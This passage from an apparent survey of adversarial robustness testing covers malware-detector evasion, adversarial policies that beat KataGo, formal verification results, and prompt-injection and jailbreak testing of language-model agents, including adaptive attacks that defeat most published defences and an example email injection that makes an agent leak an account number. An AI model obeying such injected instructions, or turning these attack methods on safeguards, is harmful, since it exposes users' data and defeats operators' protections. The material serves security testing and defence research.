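In their own test, Scano and colleagues run the original and altered apps and compare their logs and calls to the operating system. Using edits that passed this test, they evaded four detectors within a few queries and roughly halved the number of detections on VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many commercial scanners. The detectors were therefore still vulnerable even in tests that avoided the earlier mistakes.

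*DeepTrust* (2025) gives the rules of a competition for Android malware detectors that tests feature-space and problem-space attacks separately. In the feature-space track, the attack can change 25, 50 or 100 of about 1.46 million yes-or-no features. In the problem-space track, an attacker who knows nothing about the model edits real apps, changing at most 100 features. A detector enters the feature-space ranking only if it flags at most 1% of harmless apps, because otherwise a detector that flagged every app would win.

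Some detectors avoid the padding problem by design, because adding content to a file, such as text from a video game, can't lower its malice score. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) generalises this idea, but the guarantee covers only a stated set of edits, and an attacker may find one outside it.

### Reinforcement-learning policies

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. The result is a policy, which chooses an action for each situation. A single wrong action may do no harm, so testers look at the outcome of a whole game or drive.

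One kind of test makes small changes to what the policy observes. PA-AD, an attack that *CIVA* (2026) describes, trains a second policy to choose the changes. The attacker's reward at each step is the victim's reward with the sign reversed, so it learns to

maximise E[-(r₁ + r₂ + ... + r_T)], subject to ‖δ_t‖∞ ≤ ε at every step

where r_t is the victim's reward and δ_t the change at step t. An attacker trained this way can learn to cause a harmless-looking mistake now that costs the victim a lot later, which a separate PGD attack on each observation would not plan for.

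The other kind of test leaves the observations alone and trains an opponent to exploit the policy. The best-known example is an attack on KataGo, the strongest open-source program for the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) used an adversary that could only place stones or pass during a game, like any player.

KataGo learns by playing against itself. Wang and colleagues instead trained an adversary network from scratch on games against a frozen copy of KataGo. They used only the adversary's moves as training data, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When planning ahead, the adversary used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, which required only grey-box access. An untrained adversary would lose every game to KataGo and learn very little, so training started against early, weak versions and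 moved on to stronger ones.

The first adversary was trained with 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo and won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without look-ahead search. It led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. After the researchers added a hand-written rule that stopped KataGo from passing in such positions, the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

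Repeating the training against the repaired program produced a different attack. The new adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning usually stays above 99% until shortly before the capture, sometimes until one move before.

The adversary won 95.7% of 1,052 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions ("visits") per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than any human. It still won 72% of 50 games against the version of KataGo without the passing rule at ten million visits, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo. The adversary loses to human amateurs, so it was not beating KataGo by playing Go well.

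People can learn the trick too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games without computer help, and won after giving it a nine-stone head start. For comparison, The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, spent months studying KataGo and then beat it 2-1 with a two-stone head start. A program's strength in normal games is a poor guide to how it will do against someone who knows its weakness.

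### Can a Go program be defended?

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games, 0.08% at first, from positions where the ring attack was under way. This worked against the original adversary, which won none of 50 games against a May 2023 network that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new networks, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

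In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences by training new adversaries against each. The first was training on many more ring positions, which later versions of KataGo had received. The second was a nine-round arms race, in which KataGo trained against the latest adversary and the adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. For the third, they built a Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the weakness came from KataGo's architecture.

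| Defended program | New attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, last adversary in the arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

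In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and the rules then forbid it from recapturing. The other attacks are all versions of the ring attack, and a human defender would hardly notice the differences.

The defences did help. The separately trained adversary won only 4% of games when the nine-round program searched 4,096 positions. FAR.AI's *Beyond the Board* reports that the ring attack's win rate against the December 2023 network fell to 27% at 65,536 visits. But the gift adversary used only 6% as much computing power as its victim's training, and the separately trained one used less than 5%.

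Go has no equivalent of ε, so Tseng and colleagues had to decide what "robust" should mean. They ask whether the program makes losing blunders that a human would avoid, how much computing power someone needs to train a successful adversary, and how far extra search protects the program. The second measure seems especially useful to testers, because a reader can compare a result such as "no adversary won after 2,000 days of GPU time" with the computing power available to an attacker.

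A newer result looks better but comes from a weaker test. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that mixes KataGo-style layers with transformer layers. Against the original ring adversary, it lost 23.91% of 720 games, compared with 70.44% for a similar network without the transformer layers. The games started from 24 positions that already contained a ring. Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary against their network, and earlier defences also learned to beat the original one.

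The published results may also be out of date. The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, and strong new networks were announced on KataGo's training site in March and April 2026. The new networks might have the same weakness, but someone would have to attack them to find out.

### Policies outside Go

Trained adversaries work in other settings too. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested them on four maps of the video game StarCraft II and two driving scenarios. In five of the six, the victim's success rate fell from at least 95% to 12% or less. In the sixth, a road intersection, it fell from 72% to 28%.

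In cooperative games, testing with a trained adversary can be meaningless, because an adversary trained to make the team fail can succeed by doing nothing. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) found that every victim scored zero against such a partner, however well the victim had learned to play. The paper instead requires the adversary to behave rationally, so it has to find a real weakness in the victim rather than sabotage the game.

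Training an opponent is also slow. MADRID, a method in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), searches for starting situations in which a policy fails, without training anything or using gradients. It can cover more situations quickly, but an opponent that adapts to the policy move by move may find weaknesses that MADRID misses.

### Speech and other signals

Speech recognisers are usually neural networks, so a tester can use a gradient attack to find a slightly altered recording that the model transcribes as a chosen command. This works if the tester can give the file directly to the model. But an attacker who wants to fool a voice assistant has to play the sound in a room, where loudspeaker distortion, echoes and background noise can easily mask the small changes.

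In a realistic test, the tester optimises the attack sound over many simulated rooms, much as testers average over simulated views of a stop sign. The tester then plays it through real loudspeakers at several distances and checks whether people nearby notice anything odd. For a telephone service, the sound has to survive the phone network's compression instead. With radar or medical sensors, the attacker likewise needs a way to produce the altered signal at the sensor or to tamper with the data afterwards.

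Tools for testing audio models are less developed than those for images. *AVISE* (Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi, 2026) notes that the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a widely used library, supports audio but takes expertise to adapt. It also cites a review that found very few methods for testing the security of generative models that work with audio or video.

### Rule-based systems

Rule-based systems have readable logic, so testers can look for faults in the rules themselves. Take an antivirus program with these rules, which it checks in order:

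1. Allow any program signed by a trusted publisher.
2. Block any program that deletes the backups and then encrypts documents.
3. Raise an alarm if an unsigned program deletes the backups and then encrypts more than 100 documents.

Rules 1 and 2 conflict when a signed program attacks the documents, and the order of the rules lets the program through. Rule 3 is unreachable because rule 2 has already blocked every program it describes. The vendor may therefore believe the alarm works when it can never go off. An attacker who knows the rules can also avoid matching any of them by encrypting the documents first and deleting the backups afterwards.

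A solver can find conflicts and unreachable rules by searching for an input that satisfies a given set of conditions, as it does for trees. The answer can be exact when the rules have simple conditions. A solver won't show that the rules describe the wrong behaviour, so a tester who knows how attackers work has to look for that. ETSI's testing report mentions symbolic AI but covers only machine-learning components, so it offers little help here.

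Many products combine rules with a learned model. Testers of these products should attack the rules and the model together, because an exception in the rules can let through a malicious file that the model would have caught.

### Systems that keep learning

Test results for a system that learns in use can become out of date, as with the spam filter described earlier. At a minimum, the operator should save each version, rerun the earlier attacks after an update, and be able to restore a previous version if one of those attacks starts to work.

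Besides rerunning old attacks, a tester has to try to influence what the system learns, for example by sending the spam filter false clicks for several weeks and counting how many it takes to get a phishing email through. The operator can compare that count with the number of accounts an attacker could plausibly control. The operator should run this test on a copy of the filter, because it would damage the live one.

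Learning in use can also help the defender. Wang and colleagues' adversary practised against a victim that did not update, and Tseng and colleagues suggest that a program that updates while someone is learning to exploit it might be harder to beat. Whether learning in use favours the attacker or the defender probably depends on who controls the data. Lempinen and colleagues describe a significant gap in both security theory and automated testing for continually learning systems.

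### The families compared

| Family | Main test method | Is an exact answer possible? | Weakest point of current testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear models | Distance formula | Yes | Assumes that features can change freely |
| Tree ensembles | Integer programming | Yes, but it can take too long | Hardened models can defeat the solver |
| Fraud and other tabular models | Search with costs and constraints for each field | Sometimes, depending on the model | Costs and constraints rest on the tester's judgement |
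| Malware detectors | Edits to real programs | Only for a stated set of edits | Weak checks that the altered malware still works |
| Neural-network classifiers | Gradient and query attacks | Rarely, by proof | Small-change limits leave out many real attacks |
| Reinforcement-learning policies | A trained adversary | Not for large games such as Go | Old adversaries make new defences look strong |
| Speech models | Gradient attacks, then playback | Rarely, by proof | Too little testing with real sound and equipment |
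| Rule-based systems | Search for conflicts, unreachable rules and loopholes | Often, for faults in the rules | Behaviour that the rules' authors did not foresee |
| Continually learning systems | Repeated tests and attacks on the learning process | At best for one saved version | Results expire, and few automated methods exist |
| Language models and agents | Repeated written attacks | No | Free-form outputs are hard to judge |

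## When can a proof replace a test?

A failed attack shows only that one search failed. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 60 problems, many with bad inputs hidden where standard attacks were unlikely to find them. A simple tool that searches with PGD found no bad input in any of them. The winning tool, whose developers had designed the problems, found a bad input in 45 of the 60.

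A certificate is a proof that no input in a stated region makes the model fail. If the proof is correct, no later attack can succeed with an input from that region.

For classifiers, testers usually try to prove local robustness. A classifier g is locally robust at an input x if

g(x′) = g(x) for every x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε

where d and ε are the distance and the limit, as in an evasion test. The definition covers one input at a time. It requires the label to stay the same, which is different from requiring it to be correct.

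No useful classifier is locally robust everywhere, because a tiny change can push an input near a decision boundary across it. ETSI also defines global robustness, which limits how much the model's output can change near any valid input, but warns that it may be infeasible to compute for large networks.

### Interval bounds

Take a network with two inputs and two hidden units. ReLU(z) equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise.

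h₁ = ReLU(x₁ - x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ - 1)

score = 2h₁ - h₂

A positive score means "malicious". The input (1, 0.5) scores 0.5. If an attacker can change each feature by up to 0.1, x₁ lies in [0.9, 1.1] and x₂ in [0.4, 0.6].

Interval arithmetic computes the range of each unit in turn. The difference x₁ - x₂ is at least 0.9 - 0.6 = 0.3 and at most 1.1 - 0.4 = 0.7, so h₁ lies in [0.3, 0.7], as does h₂. The score is therefore at least 2 × 0.3 - 0.7 = -0.1. This bound is below zero, so it does not rule out a negative score.

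The classifier is in fact robust here. Interval arithmetic combined h₁ = 0.3, which requires x₁ = 0.9, with h₂ = 0.7, which requires x₁ = 1.1, and these can't happen together. Both units are positive throughout the region, so the score simplifies to x₁ - 3x₂ + 1, and its true minimum is 0.9 - 1.8 + 1 = 0.1.

Interval bounds are conservative, so a positive bound would have proved robustness, while a negative one leaves the question open. For this input, they can prove robustness to changes of up to 0.083 per feature, although the true distance to the decision boundary is 0.125.

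### How solvers close the gap

Linear bound propagation writes the bounds as formulas in the inputs, such as x₁ - 3x₂ + 1, so x₁ must have the same value wherever it appears. In the example, it finds the true minimum.

The method loses precision when a unit is positive for some inputs in the region and zero for others. For example, in the same network, the input (0.62, 0.38) scores 0.48. With the same limit of 0.1, x₁ + x₂ - 1 lies between -0.2 and 0.2 in the region around this input. The method needs a straight line that stays above the bent ReLU function, and the tightest one gives h₂ ≤ (x₁ + x₂ - 0.8)/2. Replacing h₂ with that line gives a lower bound of -0.02 on the score. This is better than the -0.12 from interval arithmetic, but it still doesn't prove that the score stays positive.

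A solver can then branch, which means treating the two cases separately. If x₁ + x₂ is at most 1, h₂ is zero and the score is 2(x₁ - x₂), which is at least 0.08. If x₁ + x₂ is at least 1, the score is x₁ - 3x₂ + 1, which is also at least 0.08. The two cases cover the whole region, so the classifier is robust there.

Reluplex, a solver from 2017, extended a standard method for linear constraints to ReLU units and split them into cases only when necessary. Newer tools such as α,β-CROWN combine case splitting with linear bounds. The α part adjusts the slopes of the bounding lines to tighten the bound, and the β part adds the condition that defines each case to the calculation. The tool can drop a case as soon as its bound is above zero.

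Each undecided unit can double the number of cases, so 20 units can produce about a million cases and 300 can produce more than 10⁹⁰. Larger networks tend to have more undecided units, and the bounds also loosen from layer to layer. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that the problem is NP-hard and that tools for large networks are therefore usually incomplete, meaning that they produce valid proofs but may fail to prove something true.

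Solvers have improved greatly. One standard problem set uses 45 small networks, each with 300 units, that tell aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. According to Ladner and colleagues, the original verification runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 cases within a limit of about two minutes per case, though on newer hardware.

### What the 2026 competition found

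The main track of VNN-COMP 2026 had 3,373 cases on 467 networks, which ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. A tool solves a case by proving the required property or by finding a counterexample, an input that violates it. α,β-CROWN came first, solving 3,164 cases (93.8%). The table shows its results on six of the 24 problem sets.

| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
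|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Malware classifiers | 102,000 to 1.5 million | 121 | 29 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign readers | 905,000 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Size alone is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG-16 was the largest network in the competition, but in some of its cases the attacker could change only one pixel. The vision transformers are tiny, yet α,β-CROWN left 77 of 200 cases unsolved with an L∞ limit of just 1/255. (The designers had removed the easiest cases and those with known adversarial examples.)

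Solvers have bugs. The organisers recorded incorrect results or missing counterexamples for eight of the 13 tools, including one case for α,β-CROWN, 94 for NeuralSAT and 955 for Agate. Agate's developer partly blames a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. These totals include both bad counterexamples and false proofs. False proofs are much worse for security because they can persuade a tester to stop looking.

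False proofs can also go unnoticed. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer cases, 77 more than the winner, and lost no points. But the designers had removed nearly all the cases with adversarial examples, so a tool that answered "robust" every time would have scored just as well. ACT's result may still be a real advance.

Because of rounding, a proof may also not hold for the deployed model. Many proofs assume exact arithmetic, but a deployed model rounds its numbers, so an input very close to the decision boundary can get different labels from different software. A careful tester would run a second solver and check every counterexample on the deployed model. Researchers are working on solvers that produce a proof for another program to check, and the organisers hope to require such proofs eventually.

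A second solver may be getting easier to build. Two developers at Stony Brook University used an AI coding tool to build Vibecheck in two months, and it finished as runner-up, solving 3,108 cases without a penalty. But one of the two is a verification expert who also helps to organise the competition.

Relying on proofs can also make a network much less accurate, because developers have to train it specially to make it easier to verify. On CIFAR-10 with an L∞ limit of 8/255, one leading network of this kind classified 57.19% of unaltered images correctly, and α,β-CROWN certified 35.49%. RobustBench's best model has much higher figures for both, but its robust accuracy was measured with attacks rather than proofs. With a smaller limit of 2/255, a specially trained network reached 83.54% accuracy and 66.04% certified accuracy.

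### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a certificate without analysing the network's internals. The tester makes many copies of an input, adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every number in each copy, classifies the copies, and takes the most common label as the result. The certificate applies to this voting procedure, not to the original classifier.

If the winning label gets a share of at least p_A over all possible noise, no change with an L2 size below

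R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A)

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse-normal function. It gives 2.33 for 0.99, because a normally distributed value is less than 2.33 standard deviations above its mean 99% of the time. With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, R is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16.

The method works because the clouds of noisy copies around the old and new inputs overlap heavily when the change is small compared with σ, so the vote can't change much. After a change of L2 size r, the label's share of the vote is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) - r/σ). In the example, the label still has at least 91% of the vote after a change of 0.5, and the guaranteed share falls to 50% only at a change of 1.16.

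Nobody can test all possible noise, so the tester estimates p_A from a sample. If 688 noisy copies all get the same label, the tester can be 99.9% confident that p_A is at least 0.99. The certificate therefore has a small, known chance of being wrong.

For a 32-by-32 colour image, a radius of 1.16 covers a shift of about 5/255 in every pixel value at once, but not a shift of 8/255, which has an L2 size of 1.74. Adding more noise doesn't necessarily increase the radius, because it also makes the images harder to classify. If doubling σ to 1 reduced p_A to 0.8, the radius would shrink to 0.84.

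### Estimates that look like guarantees

If a function has a Lipschitz constant K, moving its input by a distance d changes its output by at most K × d. A classifier that gives an input a score of s therefore can't change its label within a distance of s/K. In the two-unit network, multiplying the limits of the two layers gives K = 2 × 3 = 6 under L∞. This guarantees the label of the input that scores 0.5 up to a distance of 0.083, the same as interval bounds gave. The network's steepest slope is 4, which gives the true distance of 0.125.

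ETSI suggests that a smaller constant K generally means a more robust network. Comparing networks by K is fair only if their scores are on the same scale, since scaling up the scores raises K without changing any decision.

The CLEVER score estimates the safe distance by sampling. The tester measures the gradient at random points near the input, uses the statistics of extreme values to estimate the steepest slope, and divides the winning label's lead by that slope. Because the samples can miss a steep spot, the result is only an estimate of a lower bound on the change an attacker needs, though ETSI describes it as a lower boundary. Gradient masking can also inflate the score. If the gradient is zero at every sampled point, the score indicates unlimited robustness. CLEVER is therefore not a certificate, but it may help a tester decide which inputs to attack first.

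### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate covers only the stated kind of change, so one for small changes offers no protection against padded malware.

Ghiasi and colleagues (2020) showed that a wrong label can come with a valid certificate. Their Shadow Attack changes a picture by far more than the certified radius, but smoothly, for example by shifting its colours, so that it still looks natural. The attack searches for a version well inside the wrong class, where all the neighbouring pictures get the same wrong label. The certificate for the altered picture is mathematically correct, because small changes won't alter the label, but it doesn't show that the label is right.

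A certificate is still useful when a tester starts from a picture with a known label and the attacker is limited to small changes. The tester can check the model's answer against the label, and the certificate shows that no such change will alter that answer. But the operator of a live system doesn't know what a picture looked like before an attacker changed it.

Proofs are most convincing for small networks with a written requirement and known input ranges. The collision-avoidance networks are a good example because their requirements concern ranges of aircraft positions and speeds rather than small changes to one recorded flight. In another VNN-COMP problem set, tools must determine whether safety conditions for simple control systems hold in every state within given bounds, and α,β-CROWN solved all 12 cases. For such a requirement, a proof can replace a very large number of tests, though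 someone still has to check that the requirement and the model of the system are right.

### Language models and agents

It is hard even to say what to prove about a language model, because a small change to a sentence, such as adding the word "not", can reverse its meaning, while a small change to a picture's pixels leaves it looking the same.

VNN-COMP includes 1,080 language cases that work around this. The designers turned sentences and their paraphrases into lists of 30 numbers and drew a box around each group. The solver had to prove that a classifier with 128 hidden units gave everything in the box the same label, or find a counterexample. α,β-CROWN solved every case, proving 418 and finding counterexamples for the other 662. But the proofs don't cover the language model that turned the sentences into numbers, and a counterexample may not correspond to any real sentence.

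In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) tried something similar on guardrail classifiers, which screen a language model's inputs or outputs for harmful content. They trained three classifiers, the largest with eight billion parameters, but checked only the final layer. Every box they drew around toxic prompts contained points that the classifier would let through. They call these points safety holes but can't turn them back into text. Boxes in a space with so many dimensions are mostly empty, so an attacker may not be able to use the holes.

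Proofs about the inside of a language model still cover only its parts. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, studied single attention heads, the units that determine which earlier words the model draws on. Finding the worst case for one head is NP-hard with as few as two tokens (words or pieces of words) if both can vary freely, but it is easy for a fixed list of word substitutions. On GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 144 heads, Ataei's bounds were typically four to twenty times tighter than those from linear bound propagation. This is progress, but it is far from a proof that a current chatbot resists every jailbreak.

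Testers can prove some facts about full-size models if they fix the prompt. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that searches the tree of possible replies for harmful ones and adds up their probabilities. If the first three tokens of a reply have probabilities of 0.1, 0.02 and 0.5 and are already harmful, the chance of a harmful reply is at least 0.001. Because this is a lower limit, it can prove that a danger exists but not that the model is safe. The tester has to rely on sampling for an upper limit. If a thousand sampled replies are all harmless, the tester can say with 99% confidence that the chance of harm is below about 0.5% for that prompt. Both limits also depend on a reliable way to recognise harmful text.

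Proofs can do more for agents, because they can cover the software around the model while assuming the worst about the model. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) considers agents that fix a plan before reading anything untrusted. Suppose an agent has to summarise an email, and the email tells it to send the user's account number to a web address. If the software withdraws the web tool as soon as the agent opens the email, the call will fail even if the model obeys. Dongol gives a computer-checked proof that permanently withdrawing every tool an injection could use prevents injections from leaking anything the plan wouldn't have revealed anyway.

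The theorem assumes that each injection triggers a single call, that secrets don't affect when the model obeys an injection, and that the attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their timing. It doesn't cover injections that do damage without leaking data, or agents whose model chooses every step. The protection also limits what the agent can do, since an agent that loses its email tool after reading a message can't reply to it. Software that blocked every call would satisfy the theorem too, so testers still have to check that the agent can do its job.

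A proof about a design may not hold for the program that people run. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) addresses this by proving security theorems about the executable program that calls the model. That program tracks where each piece of data came from, and the guarantee covers every agent that runs on it.

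## How are language models and the agents built on them tested?

Proofs cover so little of a language model's behaviour that testers mostly have to attack the model instead. They write or generate text, get it into the model's input, and check whether the model does something it shouldn't. Whether a response is good depends on whose role the tester is playing.

In a jailbreak test, the tester plays a user asking for something forbidden, such as help making a weapon, and the model passes if it refuses. In a direct prompt-injection test, the tester also types into the chat, but tries to make the model act against the interests of the business that runs the service, for example by getting a car dealer's chatbot to promise a price. In an indirect test, the user is innocent, and the tester plants instructions in an email, web page or document that the model will read.

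Refusing is not enough to pass an indirect test. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the user's request is still legitimate, so the model should ignore the planted instructions and finish the job. An assistant that stopped work whenever it met a strange email would leak nothing, but anyone could disable it by sending one.

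### Running a test

The OWASP AI Exchange, which counts jailbreaks as a form of prompt injection, gives a procedure that suits all three kinds of test. Suppose a company wants to test an assistant that reads employees' email, searches their calendars and sends messages.

The testers start by collecting known attacks from a public repository or a testing tool. They check that the collection covers the main strategies, such as overriding earlier instructions, confusing the model about who is speaking, and encoding text so that a filter doesn't recognise it. They set aside attacks whose success wouldn't matter to the company, which might include getting the assistant to write a rude poem.

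A public collection won't contain attacks on this company's customer list, so the testers have to write those themselves. They also look for ways to abuse the assistant's capabilities, such as making it email the list to an outsider. This work takes imagination and a good understanding of the system.

Testers then write a detector for each attack, an automatic check for whether it worked. For example, if they plant a fake account number in a mailbox, a program can search outgoing mail for that number. Checking the system's actions usually works better than scanning the model's replies for signs of them. Some harmful replies match no simple pattern, so a person or another model has to judge them.

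Testers have to send attacks through every channel the assistant reads, which might include messages, attachments, calendar invitations and tool output. The attacks should pass through the same route and filters as real outside data, which may require a special test interface. The model version, instructions, tools and permissions should match the ones in daily use.

Testers then vary the attacks, by swapping in synonyms or changing the format, and run each test several times. They should also try attacks that build up over a conversation. Cisco tested 15 commercial models with both single-message and multi-message attacks, according to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 2.7% of single-message attacks succeeded, compared with 24.7% of those spread over several messages. Amazon's Nova Micro showed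 the opposite pattern, with 64.9% of single-message attacks and 30.9% of multi-message attacks succeeding, so testers can't use either figure to predict the other.

Finally, the testers fail the assistant if the possible harm is unacceptable given how likely the attack is. OWASP AI Exchange tells testers to assume that attackers know every attack in the collection. The likelihood of indirect injection therefore depends mostly on whether an outsider can get text in front of the model unnoticed, which for an email assistant only requires sending an email. If an attack sets off an alarm and staff can respond in time, the company might accept the risk. Testers give little credit for resistance to varied wording, because it only stops attackers who make little effort. They repeat the procedure before deployment and regularly afterwards.

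### AgentDojo

Much of the research on indirect injection uses AgentDojo, a public benchmark from 2024 that simulates office software, a bank, a travel service and a workplace chat. Each test case combines a user task with an injected task. For example, the user might ask who is coming to a meeting, while the calendar entry contains an instruction to email a stranger. A program then checks whether the agent completed each task.

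*RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) defines the benchmark's three measures. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes without an attack. Utility under attack is the share of attacked cases in which the agent still completes the user's task. The attack success rate is the share of attacked cases in which it completes the attacker's task.

Utility under attack and attack success rate don't have to add up to 100%, because an agent can do both the user's task and the attacker's, or neither. For Gemma-4-12B, a fairly small open model, Dhouib and colleagues measured 64.0% utility under attack and a 39.5% attack success rate. These add up to 103.5%, so the agent did both tasks in at least 3.5% of cases. A user who saw only that their own task was finished might not suspect an attack.

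PromptGuard, a filter that screens what the agent reads, cut the attack success rate to 16.1%, but it also cut utility under attack to 42.9%, because blocking an email removes the information the user needed along with the injected text. Judging the filter by attack success rate alone would therefore make it look much better than it is.

AgentDojo comes with a fixed set of attacks. These were a reasonable challenge when it appeared, but many defences now block them. Testers can replace these attacks with their own.

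### Searching for better attacks

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes four ways of finding new attacks, all of which follow the same loop. The attacker proposes candidates, scores them, selects the most promising, and updates whatever produces the next batch.

Gradient methods work well on images but are unreliable on language models. Text consists of separate tokens, so a tester can't change a word by 1/255 as they can a pixel. The best-known method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), uses the gradient to estimate which token swaps will make a forbidden answer more likely, tries them, keeps the best and repeats. In its standard form, it takes 500 steps of 512 queries, or 256,000 in total, to find a string of 20 tokens. It also needs access to the model's parameters.

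In the reinforcement-learning version, a second language model writes the attacks. It makes five attempts per session, receiving the target's response and a score after each, and its reward is the best of the five scores. Nasr and colleagues ran 32 sessions for each test case and used the rewards to adjust the attacking model's parameters to make it better at beating the particular defence.

The third method also uses a language model to write attacks but does not change that model's parameters. Another model scores each attempt from 1 to 10, and the program stores the attempt with its score and a description of what happened. The program shows some of these earlier attempts to the attacking model, which writes eight new versions. The graded score, like the loss in an image attack, lets the program detect a near miss.

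People, like search programs, can write an attack, watch what the agent does and edit the text. People don't need a numerical score, and they can switch to a completely different idea when one stops working. Search programs tend to reuse what worked last time, so thousands of successful attacks may be rewordings of a few, as Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports.

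Automated attackers can also exploit the scoring. One that Nasr and colleagues trained got high scores by repeating a phrase so often that the target was likely to echo it, which had nothing to do with the defence. The researchers therefore checked the attacks by hand before counting them.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues used these methods on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. For most of the defences, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, based on fixed attacks or on generic search programs not adapted to the defence. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

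Seven of the defences can be added to any model. Spotlighting marks outside text to distinguish it from trusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text. Protect AI, PIGuard, PromptGuard and Model Armor are filters. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if any tool call appears in both runs, since that call probably came from an injection.

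The table shows how the seven performed on AgentDojo. The attack figures come from 80 cases, and the adaptive attack is the search that uses a language model.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
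| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

PIGuard was the hardest defence to beat with Gemini, but it cut the number of ordinary tasks the agent could do by about half. GPT-5 Mini held up better than Gemini, though attackers still succeeded about half the time or more. The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, so a tester using only that attack couldn't have told these eight systems apart.

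The other five defences did no better. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore instructions in outside data, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, and the search raised this to 96%. StruQ, which uses similar training, failed in every case tested. RPO and Circuit Breakers, two defences against jailbreaks, failed 98% and 100% of the time. Data Sentinel checks whether outside text stops a model from repeating a secret key. The reinforcement-learning attacker learned to redirect the main model without disturbing the key check and got past the defence every time.

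Knowing how a defence works can help an attacker a lot. Against MELON on the open model Llama-3.3-70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacking model was not told about the defence. When the attacking model was given a full description, it wrote instructions that took effect only in the first of MELON's two runs, and the success rate rose to 95%.

Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, and the participants beat every challenge. On the 29 scenarios that the search program also attempted, at least one person succeeded in every one, while the program succeeded in 69%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because many people attacked each scenario and the program got a single run of up to 800 queries. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. One beat the program, with 75%, and the other two did worse.

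The attackers in this study had advantages that real ones may lack. For example, the search program had access to each filter's confidence score and plenty of computing power. Nasr and colleagues chose this setup because they wanted to know whether the defences could be beaten, rather than how much effort that would take. They left out agents that fix their plan before reading outside data, like the ones Dongol analysed, because most of the attacks couldn't have worked against them.

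### How much comes from adapting?

He and colleagues repeated the comparison in June 2026 with seven defences on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The highest success rate against each defence averaged 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On another small model, Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

The two averages come from different test cases, however. He and colleagues ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but the adaptive ones on only 40, because running them all would have cost too much, and they chose the 40 from cases they knew to be vulnerable. Fixed attacks might also have done better than 21.7% on those 40, so some of the gap probably comes from the choice of cases rather than from adapting the attacks.

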